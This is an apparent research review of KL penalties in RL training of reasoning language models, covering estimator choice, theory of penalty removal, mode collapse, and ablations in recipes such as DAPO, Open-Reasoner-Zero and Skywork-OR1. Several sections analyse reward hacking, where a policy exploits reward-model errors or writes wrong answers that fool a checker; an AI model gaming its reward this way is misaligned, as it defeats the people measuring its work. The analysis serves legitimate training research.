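Training on math problems can't have taught Qwen much biology, so the large relative gain outside mathematics needs another explanation. A plausible one is that RL taught the model to give its answers in a usable form, and a strong penalty kept it from learning even that. In Liu and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 18.2% before RL on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the model was probably failing to state its answers in a form the grader could read. RL without a penalty raised the score to 81.7%, but with k2 or k3 in the loss, the model scored only about 30%.

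The same could have happened on a smaller scale in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, whose score before training can depend on the prompt format, and the paper reports separate baselines with and without a chat template. Llama had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain this way, and its improvement on the science questions was small. Counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would test this explanation.

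The advantage of k1 in the reward could also come partly from less random answers. The team evaluated its models at the training temperature of 1, and k1 in the reward led to lower entropy. A policy with lower entropy gives its most likely answer more often, which raises average accuracy whenever that answer is usually right, even if what the model can solve hasn't changed. Scoring only each model's most likely answer would remove this effect. There is no direct evidence yet for either explanation.

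### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous systems, samples are always somewhat stale. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested an asynchrony level of 10, at which a response can come from a policy about ten updates old. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Both runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Each prompt got 16 responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and training lasted up to 350 steps with β = 0.005.

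Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. For the MATH runs, k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every evaluation task.

No common configuration has a correct gradient for whole responses on samples this old, so a biased penalty was evidently enough to stabilize these runs. It may have worked indirectly, by keeping both the current policy and the policy that generated the samples close to the same fixed reference, and therefore close to each other. A penalty toward a recent copy of the policy would act on the gap between them directly, but the experiment didn't include one.

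The failure of k1 in the loss is less informative here than in the earlier runs. At β = 0.005, k1 adds very little noise, and the run with no penalty was also unstable, so the lack of a working penalty is enough to explain the result. The large values of k3 in the reward remain a problem even at this β. A token that is 1,000 times more likely under the reference than under the policy lowers the response's reward by about 5 points, five times the reward for a correct answer.

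These experiments use models of at most 8 billion parameters and runs of a few hundred steps. Tang and Munos expect that the choice of divergence might matter more in long RL runs, where the policy can move far from the reference, but they leave testing this to later work. The results are also hard to apply to longer responses. With k1 in the reward, the penalty adds up over the response while the reward for a correct answer stays at 1. If the per-token KL stays the same, lengthening the response from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens makes the total penalty 32 times as large. A β of 0.05 that worked well in the short runs would then have to fall to about 0.0016 to keep the same balance between penalty and reward.

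## What theory predicts when the penalty is removed

A β of 0.0016 is already close to zero, and some reasoning recipes drop the penalty entirely. The usual worry is that training will then collapse, which can mean at least four failures: the policy exploits errors in the reward, its text becomes unreadable, its responses lose their variety, or training breaks down numerically. Numerical breakdown depends on step sizes and gradient noise, so we can't predict it from the objective alone. For the other three failures, the closed-form optimum π∗ ∝ π_ref exp(R/β) gives definite predictions, but these depend on whether the reward is learned or comes from a correct checker.

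### A learned reward with errors

As β shrinks, the factor exp(R/β) magnifies differences in reward until the highest-scoring responses have all the probability. Of all the strings a language model could write, the one a reward model scores highest is likely to be one whose score is too high. Suppose ordinary responses score 1, one nonsense string scores 4, and the reference model produces that string once in a billion responses. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces it about once in 300 responses. At β = 0.1, it produces almost nothing else. The switch comes at β = 3/ln(10⁹), or 0.145, where the string's extra reward equals the extra KL penalty for producing it.

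With a learned reward, removing the penalty should therefore lead to exploitation if training ever samples a string that the reward model overrates. The output becomes unreadable if that string is unreadable, as in the GPT-2 run whose policy kept repeating "easily".

Keeping the penalty may not prevent this either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur in the reference's own responses. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. The paper proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL, while their true quality stays no better than the reference's.

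Suppose the reward error on a response from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy that follows the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes responses with errors above 1,000 raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Writing responses with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Raising β doesn't help, because some other policy always has a larger gain at a smaller divergence. If the error has a light tail instead, exceeding t with probability e^(−t), the smallest divergence that adds 10 is 7.6 nats.

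The prediction reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. The optimal policy's true quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, assuming that quality has no upper bound. Taken alone, this theorem would be a reason to use a weak penalty even with a learned reward. But Kwa and colleagues concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality. In measurements of overoptimization, quality eventually falls as the policy moves away from the reference, which also suggests that the assumption fails.

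Two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were tested for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search found high-scoring token sequences, but they were too improbable to be worth exploiting. A policy that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and reward models trained in other ways could behave differently.

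The heavy-tail result also applies only when the reward can grow very large. It doesn't apply to a checker that returns 0 or 1, because a response that the policy produces 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward.

### How much accuracy a small penalty costs

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives explicit formulas for the optimum's success rate and its KL divergence from the reference when the checker is always right. The optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which determines its success rate. The table gives the success rate and the divergence for the earlier example, a problem that the reference solves 20% of the time. The last column is β times the KL, the amount the penalty subtracts from the average reward.

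| β | Success rate of the optimum | KL from the reference (nats) | Cost in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 1.61 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 1.61 | 0.0016 |

The KL stops rising at ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The policy can become fully accurate by dropping the wrong answers and multiplying the probability of each correct one by five, which makes the log-ratio ln 5 for every response it generates. Dymetman proves that no other fully accurate policy is as close to the reference. At β = 0.001, the penalty for this minimum divergence subtracts 0.0016 from the reward, and the optimal policy fails less than once in 10⁴³³ attempts.

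The result is nearly the same for much harder problems. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it must diverge from the reference by at least ln(10⁶), or 13.8 nats, which adds a penalty of 0.014 at β = 0.001. The optimal policy still almost never fails. At larger values of β, the reference's success rate does matter, so the same β leads to different optimal success rates on different prompts. For the optimal policy to succeed 90% of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

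A small penalty therefore barely limits the accuracy a policy can reach, and removing it can't raise that limit by much. If dropping the penalty improves a model's scores, the gain must come from how it changes the path of training. For example, a policy may drift much further from the reference than necessary on its way to a better policy. At 200 nats from the reference, it loses 0.2 of reward at β = 0.001, which is a real obstacle even though the final optimum is only a few nats away from the reference.

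*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) attributes the limits of reasoning RL to the reverse KL penalty, which it says confines the policy to responses that are common under the base model. This fairly describes the optimum at β = 1. At β = 0.001, however, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to the only correct solution, even if its reference probability is one in a million. The practical difficulty is finding that solution, which takes about a million samples with or without a penalty.

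### At zero, every correct policy ties

All correct answers earn the same reward, so exp(R/β) multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor and preserves the ratios between them. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference restricted to correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Sampling from it is the same as sampling from the reference and discarding the wrong answers.

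Suppose the 20% of the reference model's responses that are correct split into 15% that use algebra, 4.9% that use geometry and 0.1% that use an unusual shortcut. In the filtered model, these shares become 75%, 24.5% and 0.5%. When β is zero, the filtered model has no advantage over a policy that always uses algebra or one that always uses the shortcut. Every policy that is always correct earns an average reward of 1, so the details of training determine which one the model ends up with.

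Ordinary gradient ascent favors the common methods. If the policy is a table with one logit per outcome, the exact gradient for each logit is the outcome's probability times its advantage. At the start, the algebra logit rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, the geometry logit at 0.039 and the shortcut logit at 0.0008. If all wrong answers are treated as a single outcome and the policy follows this gradient in very small steps, algebra accounts for 97.5% of the correct responses by the time accuracy reaches 99%, and geometry has fallen from 24.5% to 2.5%.

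By contrast, the natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the output probabilities, raises the logits of all correct outcomes by the same amount, so it reaches the filtered model without any penalty. Real networks share parameters between responses and learn from noisy samples, so neither calculation describes them exactly. But together the calculations show that the update rule can cause a loss of variety at β = 0 even when the objective doesn't favor less variety.

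*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes mode collapse to the expected-return objective, and treats the KL term as only counteracting that objective and needing careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the algebra example, the three methods would then be equally likely.

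Restoring a small KL penalty breaks the tie, giving the filtered model a slight advantage. A model that always uses algebra has a KL of ln(1/0.15), or 1.90 nats, which is 0.29 nats more than the filtered model's. At β = 0.001, this difference amounts to 0.0003 of reward. An accuracy gain of 0.03 percentage points would outweigh it.

### Loss of diversity with the penalty in place

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against this kind of loss, because the regularized optimum gives every possible action some probability. That probability is indeed positive, but it can be too small for the action ever to appear.

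GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, calculate how small it can be. Dividing the optimum's probability for one response by its probability for another cancels the normalizing constant and leaves

log(π∗(y₁)/π∗(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β.

If the reference gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two good responses the same score, so with a learned reward and a weak penalty, the optimal policy has almost no variety. Binary rewards avoid this problem only if nothing else is added to the reward. At the same β, a bonus of 0.01 for correct formatting or a shorter response makes a correct answer that earns it about 22,000 times as likely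 as an equally probable one that doesn't.

When two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero and β has no effect on their ratio. Weakening the penalty therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. The forward KL's optimum, βπ_ref/(c − R), also preserves the ratio between responses with equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore reject the common view that the reverse KL concentrates on a few kinds of response while the forward KL covers them all. They argue that this view comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, that can't match a target with several peaks. A more flexible distribution can match such a target under either divergence.

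The paper's title overstates the equal-reward result. Under the paper's definition, a policy is diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. The filtered model in the algebra example fails this test because the shortcut's share is still only 0.5%. Yet no method has become less likely relative to another, and the shortcut's probability has risen fivefold. With equal rewards, the formula implies that RL adds no variety among correct answers, but not that it removes any.

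Their experiments on a language model show a larger loss than this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favored. The optimal policy would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the runs didn't reach the optimum. A likely reason is that the policy gradient tends to favor common answers.

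Their remedy, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives a bonus to good responses that are rare under the reference. Among the sampled responses whose reward is above a threshold, the program picks the one with the highest reference probability, z. It then gives every other response y above the threshold the reward

R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

If each method in the algebra example were a single response, the shortcut would earn a bonus of 0.001 × ln 150, or 0.005, at β = 0.001, which is enough to make it as likely as algebra at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with the modified reward gave both answers about equally often. A possible drawback is that the bonus cancels the reference's preferences among accepted responses, so at the optimum a garbled response with the right final answer is as likely as a clear one.

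Dymetman gives another reason why a small penalty might fail to preserve variety. A network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which has to assign the right probabilities at every point where a response can branch. Memorizing one correct response is much easier. Since a small β gives accuracy far more weight than divergence, the best policy the network can represent may be narrow.

The paper illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it, so the last token can't depend directly on the first. After training at β = 0.2, the policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222. After training at β = 0.1, it gave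 97% to 000 alone.

The bigram restriction explains only part of this loss. In a fully accurate bigram policy, the second token has to determine both of the others, so at most three correct sequences can appear. A policy that picks a first token at random and copies it twice is fully accurate and produces 000, 111 and 222. If it produces them in the base model's proportions, it is closer to the base model than a policy that produces only 000, so its penalized reward is higher at every β. The optimizer must therefore cause the drop from three sequences to one.

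Dymetman found a similar effect with a less restricted model that could represent the filtered model exactly. When β was small, gradient ascent from the base model still concentrated on a few sequences. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced this concentration.

The paper suggests minimizing the forward KL from the filtered model instead, which rewards covering all the correct answers. In the bigram example, this keeps more variety, but the policy is correct only about 39% of the time. When the model can't represent the filtered model, variety and accuracy trade off under any divergence.

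### What carries over to a checker

With a checker, theory predicts exploitation only if the checker makes mistakes, because a wrong response that it accepts earns as much reward as a correct one.

A small KL penalty protects unevenly against wrong responses that fool the checker. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference's responses to each problem is of this kind. On a problem that the reference solves 20% of the time, 0.05% of the optimal policy's responses fool the checker when β is small. On a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts, the figure is 99%. Lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 changes neither number, because correct responses and those that fool the checker earn the same reward and so keep the ratio they had in the reference. At β = 0, the objective no longer fixes that ratio, and training could settle on either kind.

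The prediction of unreadable text also came from learned rewards that scored some nonsense highly. A checker that scores only the final answer neither rewards nor penalizes garbled reasoning itself, so even a small KL penalty can strongly discourage it. If a response of 1,000 tokens diverges from the reference by an extra 0.5 nats per token because its language is garbled, the increase totals 500 nats. At β = 0.001, this subtracts 0.5 from the reward, half of what a correct answer earns, so garbled text would have to improve accuracy a lot to make up for it.

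The penalty protects variety of wording in a similar way. A model that always writes one exact text has a KL equal to minus the log of that text's reference probability. For a 1,000-token text averaging 0.3 nats per token, that is 300 nats, or a penalty of 0.3 in reward at β = 0.001. A model that always uses algebra but varies its wording as the reference does has a penalty only 0.0003 larger than the filtered model's. Removing a small penalty therefore reduces protection for the language of a response much more than for the choice of method.

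## Which reasoning recipes drop the penalty, and on what evidence

In theory, removing a small KL penalty should barely change the accuracy a policy can reach if the checker is reliable. In 2025, several teams building open reasoning models removed it. Most changed other parts of training at the same time, so their results don't show what removing the penalty did. A few ran an ablation, which changes one component and keeps the rest fixed.

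### The reasons developers give

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 math problems, using a variant of GRPO also called DAPO. They consider the KL penalty unnecessary for this training. They reason that RL from human feedback should adjust a model's behavior while keeping the model close to where it began, but that a model learning to write a long chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning before an answer, can end up far from its starting distribution.

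The strength of this argument depends on β. Early in their training run, the model almost never went back to check its own steps, but later it did. Suppose the reference begins a check with probability 0.001 at some point in a solution, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.1. The reverse KL at that point is 0.37 nats. Twenty such points in a response add up to 7.3 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.007 at β = 0.001 and by 0.73 at β = 0.1. The penalty could stop the model from learning to check its work at the larger β, but would have little effect at the smaller one.

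A base model may also have to move away from its starting policy to handle the prompt format. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, tested how much the prompt format affects Qwen's math models before any RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five math benchmarks when prompted with the bare question, but 0.0% with the template from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a base model. The template asks for the reasoning and the answer between tags, a format unfamiliar to this model. A KL penalty computed under that template would tie the policy to a reference that scored zero on these benchmarks.

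The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with the same template and 33.1% without it. Given suitable training questions, RL brought it to roughly 40% with or without the template. Much of the improvement with the template therefore came from recovering an ability the model already had.

Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero in all their experiments because a rule-based verifier, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. That argument assumes the verifier is correct. To reduce verifier errors, Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can compare more reliably. For example, the answer 11 − 2√6 became 19, the sum of 11, 2 and 6.

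The remaining reason to drop the penalty is the compute and memory that the reference model requires. Mistral, a French AI company, trained its first reasoning model, Magistral Medium, from Mistral Medium 3 with a modified GRPO without the penalty. According to *Magistral* (2025), the policy "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO, and the compute for a copy of the reference model is unjustified. The penalty requires a forward pass through that copy for every response, which takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Generation also takes about two, and the training pass about six, so the reference model adds roughly a quarter to the arithmetic. It adds less to the running time, because generation uses the hardware inefficiently and the longest responses delay the rest.

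The reasons *DAPO* and *Magistral* give for dropping the penalty don't fit together well. *DAPO* argues that the penalty restricts a reasoning model too much, while *Magistral* says it fails to hold the policy back. Each claim could be true at some value of β, but *Magistral* doesn't report the value its claim is based on. Settling the question requires comparing runs with and without the penalty.

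### The comparison in Open-Reasoner-Zero

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, published one of the two direct tests behind dropping the KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. Each step sampled 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and made one gradient update to the policy, so every sample came from the current policy.

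Hu and colleagues compared three training runs of a 7B model, one without a KL term, one with a KL loss and one with a KL penalty in the reward. The run without a KL term had the highest average accuracy across MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and its responses grew longest. Both kinds of penalty slowed training. They add that leaving out the penalties saves computation and removes a setting to tune.

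The result is a set of curves, and the text doesn't include final scores, the size of β, or the estimator used. The estimator matters for the KL loss because k3 would have pulled the policy toward the reference, while k1 would have added only noise. The comparison therefore shows that two particular settings did worse than no penalty, but not whether a weaker penalty would have done as well.

The penalty's placement may explain part of the difference in length. Hu and colleagues set PPO to credit each token with all later rewards at full weight. If the KL penalty in the reward is a sum over tokens, as in the usual PPO arrangement, every additional token adds to it. If the policy diverges by 0.05 nats per token and its responses grow from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, the extra 200 nats subtract 0.2 from the reward at β = 0.001. The longer reasoning would then have to raise accuracy by 20 percentage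 points to offset the larger penalty.

The accuracy curves are more useful in this comparison than the response lengths, because longer responses are weak evidence of better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues list the Open-Reasoner-Zero code among several PPO implementations that divide each response's loss by its length. This discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer. All three runs presumably had this bias, and a KL penalty could have offset some of it.

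Hu and colleagues ran a second test on a Llama 3.1 model that had first been trained on examples of long reasoning. Training was again most stable, and final performance best, without a KL loss. They also mention early experiments in which a penalty in the reward significantly affected the model's reasoning ability. Some of these additional runs used different basic settings from the main ones, so they help check the direction of the effect but provide little evidence about its size.

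The 32B model, trained without any penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek trained the same base model with the R1-Zero method for ten times as many steps, and it scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%. This comparison is more impressive than the ablation but is weaker evidence about the penalty, because the two teams also used different algorithms, data and rewards.

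### The comparison in Skywork-OR1

The other direct test, reported in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), started from a different kind of model, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which had already learned long reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models did not have to learn an unfamiliar format, and their responses to AIME 2024 problems already averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

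The Skywork team trains in stages, each with a longer response limit than the last. For the ablation, they trained the 7B model through the first stage with k3 in the loss and β = 0.001. They then ran the second stage twice from that checkpoint, once with the same penalty and once with β = 0. Both runs used 256 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and a limit of 16,000 tokens. Both also used an entropy bonus that switched on whenever the policy's entropy fell below a target, so the run without a KL penalty still had some protection against losing diversity.

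When He et al. trained with the penalty, the KL divergence from the reference quickly fell toward zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little once the policy was close to the reference again. Without the penalty, the policy stayed farther from the reference and continued to improve. As in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the evidence is a pair of curves, with no scores in the text. He et al. set the penalty coefficient β to zero in every training stage for their released models.

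The result is surprising because, at least for this model and this β, it contradicts the remark in *Magistral* that the policy diverges regardless. It also seems to contradict the theory, under which a penalty of 0.001 leaves the best attainable accuracy almost unchanged.

Unnecessary drift from the reference, which the theory allows, could reconcile the two. In a 10,000-token response, an average difference of only 0.02 nats per token adds up to 200 nats, enough for a penalty of 0.2 even if the best policy is much closer to the reference.

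The optimizer can then reduce the penalty faster than it can raise accuracy, because the KL term gives a signal at every token while the reward gives one number per response. Most of that number's effect on any one token is noise. Undoing the drift may undo useful changes along with harmless ones. This is an inference from the loss function, and the report doesn't test it. It also doesn't explain why the same β let the policy drift during the first stage.

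The ablation covered only one nonzero value of β, on one model, so it is evidence against β = 0.001 with long responses, not against every penalty. In one of the team's longer runs, the 7B model trained without a KL term for 2,700 steps and reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The model kept improving for that long without a penalty, though a penalty might still have helped.

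### How the removal became common practice

*DAPO* is probably the recipe most often copied, but its ablation doesn't isolate the KL term. The paper adds its techniques one after another and reports accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

| Training setup | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper limit for clipping | 38 |
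| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + averaging the loss over all tokens in the batch | 42 |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

The table has no row for removing the KL penalty, and the paper doesn't report whether the plain GRPO run used one, so the 20-point gain isn't evidence for removing it. The final score does show that a 32B base model can reach 50% without the penalty.

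Later teams dropped the KL penalty while making other changes. Xiaomi's *MiMo* (2025) cites earlier papers for the removal and credits it with unleashing "the full potential of the policy model" without making training less stable. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, adopts the removal and two other techniques from *DAPO*. The experiments in *Magistral* vary the batch size, the normalization of advantages and the training data, but not the KL term.

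By the end of 2025, *Olmo 3*, from the Allen Institute for AI, described removing the KL penalty as common practice and cited *DAPO* among the precedents. The report says that removing the penalty makes updates less restricted and caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. This evidence is useful because Olmo's verifiers covered general tasks as well as mathematics, but the claim rests on the team's experience and comes without a comparison to training with the penalty.

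Some reasoning recipes keep the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists Light-R1 and Logic-RL as projects that kept a KL loss and still reported substantial improvements. DeepSeek also kept a penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2 and varied its strength by domain.

| Recipe | Model | Algorithm | KL term in the final recipe | Test of the KL term alone |
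|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Qwen2.5 base models | PPO | none | yes, against a KL loss and a KL penalty in the reward |
| *DAPO* | Qwen2.5-32B | GRPO variant | none | no |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and others | GRPO variant | none | no |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | GRPO variant | none | yes, against k3 in the loss with β = 0.001 |
| *MiMo* | MiMo | GRPO variant | none | removed along with other changes |
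| *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3 | GRPO variant | none | no |
| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3 | GRPO variant | none | removed along with other changes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GRPO variant | k3 times the token's importance ratio, in the loss; weak or absent for math | no figures given |

The table covers only published recipes. Closed laboratories rarely disclose such settings, and Yu and colleagues complain that even the published accounts of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 omit key details. The seven recipes without a penalty are also not fully independent, since several cite one another. All seven teams trained a good model without the penalty, but only two tested its removal by itself, so the other five recipes don't show what effect the removal had.

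### Tests with smaller coefficients

Two papers from 2026 varied β over the range where theory expects little effect, and give scores.

*iGRPO* (2026) proposes a version of GRPO in which the model improves on its own earlier attempts. Its best overall score, 70.23%, came with a KL coefficient of β = 0.0001, but the differences between settings were small, and the team chose β = 0 to simplify the training program. On this evidence, a very small penalty does not reduce accuracy and may slightly improve it, so the reason to remove it is convenience.

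*AGPO* (2026) compares three values on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The paper comes from work on reasoning and search advertising at the Chinese retailer JD. The scores below are the percentage chance that a single answer is correct.

| β | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GaoKao 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 | 60.1 |

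Accuracy falls as β rises on every test, by an average of 1.3 percentage points between β = 0 and β = 0.001. Any one of these differences could be chance, since the paper reports one score per setting and no spread between runs. The consistent order across five tests makes a small real effect more likely, although the tests aren't independent because they use the same three trained models.

The paper also reports how often at least one of 256 answers is correct. This measure falls if the policy stops using methods that some problems need, so it would reveal a harmful loss of diversity that single-answer accuracy can hide. The run without a penalty scored highest or tied for highest on all five tests, but its lead over β = 0.001 averaged only 0.4 points. At the strengths tested, the penalty did not measurably help the model stay able to solve a wider range of problems.

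However, *AGPO* doesn't use plain GRPO. In the setting behind these numbers, training works mainly by lowering the probability of wrong answers, and the paper argues that this makes the method less dependent on a KL constraint than GRPO or PPO. *AGPO* still reports a noticeable decline in performance at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of steps. It doesn't give figures for the decline or address whether a small penalty would have prevented it.

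Together with the earlier runs at β = 0.5 in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, these studies suggest that the KL penalty lowers scores by no measurable amount at β = 0.0001, around a point at 0.001 and more than ten points at 0.5. The models, algorithms and estimators all differ, so this is only a rough scale. Skywork-OR1, where β = 0.001 nearly halted progress, doesn't fit it well. Its responses were far longer than most, which would make the same coefficient hinder training more.

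### When RL itself lowers accuracy

All of these comparisons come from training that worked, but in *Where to Look* (2026), GRPO training failed. The visual task is to explore a scene by choosing moves until reaching a target viewpoint. A model trained on worked examples succeeded in 24.8% of trials. Single-turn GRPO lowered its success rate to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01.

The weaker penalty did worse in all four categories of the test. In the category where the starting model was strongest, its success rate fell from 40.8% to 32.8% with the stronger penalty and to 20.8% with the weaker one. The model's error rate in deciding when to stop also rose, from 2.4% to 10.9% with the stronger penalty and 23.5% with the weaker one. No run used β = 0, but the trend suggests that it would have done worse still.

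Performance on a single turn is probably a poor measure of success in a task that takes many turns. If so, the penalty helped as it does with a faulty reward model, by keeping the policy near a starting point that was better than where training was taking it. Even with the penalty, the best result came from not using this training at all. In that case, a score that falls when the penalty is weakened is a reason to examine the reward before adjusting β.

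### How far the evidence reaches

In mathematics and code, accuracy didn't break down in two long runs without a penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model trained for 1,200 steps, the last 100 on its hardest problems, and the Skywork run lasted 2,700 steps. These counts aren't comparable because a step covers a different amount of data in each project. The decline reported in *AGPO* shows that the same result can't be assumed for every algorithm.

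Most of these runs also used fairly fresh samples. Hu and colleagues made one policy update per batch, as did the Skywork team for its final 7B and 32B models. Mistral's system generates responses continuously during training, but the company limited the number in progress to twice the batch size. When *A Comedy of Estimators* tested responses about ten updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and a suitable KL penalty stabilized it. *DAPO*, however, makes 16 updates per batch without a penalty and trains well. Old samples therefore don't always require a penalty, but a team that relies on them has less reason to trust results from on-policy runs.

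Two models trained without a penalty mostly kept or improved their scores on tasks outside the training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model scored 84.9% on MMLU, up from 83.3% for its base model. After RL, Magistral Medium's score rose from 87.2% to 87.4% on Mistral's internal test of function calling and from 86.8% to 87.4% on a test of following instructions. Its accuracy on most tests with images held steady or rose, although the training used only text. Training without a penalty evidently need not cause large losses of existing ability. It is unknown whether a small penalty would have preserved more, because neither team reported these scores for a matching run that had one.

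Accuracy also doesn't reflect some changes that users would notice. In preliminary runs, Mistral's models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. The text was still coherent, but Mistral added a small reward for keeping to one language, which largely solved the problem with little loss of accuracy.

The ablations support removing the KL penalty only when a rule checks the answers and the samples are reasonably fresh. Under those conditions, removing it does no visible harm to accuracy on the trained task over runs of up to a few thousand steps, and it can help if the penalty would otherwise be strong enough to limit learning.

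## What restrains the policy when there is no penalty

With β at zero, the training objective no longer refers to the starting model. Yet Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model and Magistral Medium, both trained that way, kept or improved most of their scores on tasks outside their training data. Possible explanations include training on the policy's own samples, the limits on each update, and the way RL changes a network's weights. Researchers have tested some of these by varying the supposed restraint, but the evidence for others is only correlational.

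### On-policy sampling

RL can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled. Suppose a prompt comes up 100 times in a run, with 16 responses sampled each time. A response with a probability of one in a million has about a 0.16% chance of appearing, so training is unlikely to reinforce it unless other updates first make it more common. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses, so it raises their probability however unlikely they were.

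*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT and RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a binary reward and no KL penalty. The paper measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their other scores hardly changed. SFT caused much more forgetting for similar improvements, especially in math. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so smaller steps alone probably don't explain the difference.

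The team trained models on the chemistry questions with four objectives to find out which feature of RL mattered. Two were on-policy: GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from the policy's correct responses. The other two used fixed examples, one with only correct answers and the other with wrong answers as well. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained on-policy stayed closer to the starting model and forgot less than the others. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

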